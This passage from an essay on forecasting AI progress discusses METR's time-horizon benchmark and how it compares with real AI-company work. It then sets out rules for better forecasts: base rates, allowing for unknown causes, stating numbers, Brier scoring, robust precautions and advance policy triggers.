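A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. If a project has five such stages in a row and the AI has a 50% chance at each, it will complete the whole project about 3% of the time. In practice, a model's successes are less random than this calculation assumes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it could do reliably could make good use of it, but finding out takes time.

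Naam compares METR's benchmark with the work that AI does inside AI companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Estimates based on the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Experts who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but that would explain only part of the gap. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long for real research work. Forecasters therefore have to choose which measure matters before they look at the result.

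### Rules for forecasting AI

The failed forecasts suggest some ways to improve forecasts of AI, one of which is to separate the four kinds of forecast. "AI will replace programmers by 2030" combines a claim about what AI can do, a date, an assumption about how often it will make serious mistakes, and a prediction about how many programmers firms will employ. Hinton's remarks about radiology also combined several of these.

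A forecast should start from a trend or a base rate. The trend for time horizons comes from METR's past measurements, and the base rate for a company's promised release date is how often that company has met earlier dates. Clinical investigators ignored this kind of record when they forecast their own timetables. A forecaster who starts from a trend should then ask whether its causes will last.

Some probability should go to causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose an analyst calculates that a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing disastrously, as NASA's managers believed of the shuttle. Suppose she also admits a 1% chance that her analysis has missed something important, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

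0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/9,100

When a forecaster calculates that an event is extremely unlikely, almost all of its overall probability comes from the chance that she is wrong. Refining the calculation would hardly change the answer, so her estimate is only as good as the evidence that the calculation leaves nothing out.

Forecasters should also state numbers, as Fermi did when Rabi asked what he meant by "remote". For example, anyone could check the forecast "There is a 70% chance that METR's central estimate for the best public model will be between 60 and 270 hours on 31 March 2027." The forecaster should say how the other 30% divides between lower figures, higher figures and the possibility that METR publishes no usable estimate. These numbers are only illustrative, but the range, date and named source leave little room to argue later about what the forecast meant.

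Someone has to score each forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a figure will fall within a range, her Brier score is 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Like a weather forecaster, she should make many forecasts that come due soon and keep the bad ones on record. She can get this practice from forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and hiring, but not from forecasts of AGI.

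Finally, a plan is better if it still works when the forecast is wrong. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can then agree to take it with someone who puts it at 30%. Evacuating the islanders before Castle Bravo would have been a precaution of this kind.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments should make governments reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. On the middle forecast in the table, METR's time horizon would reach three working weeks in early 2027, though only at a 50% success rate and on tidy tasks. Anthropic's experience suggests setting such triggers well below the level where danger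 begins. Its August assessment had been public for only a few months when METR's estimate reached the line, and the company had planned to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by then.
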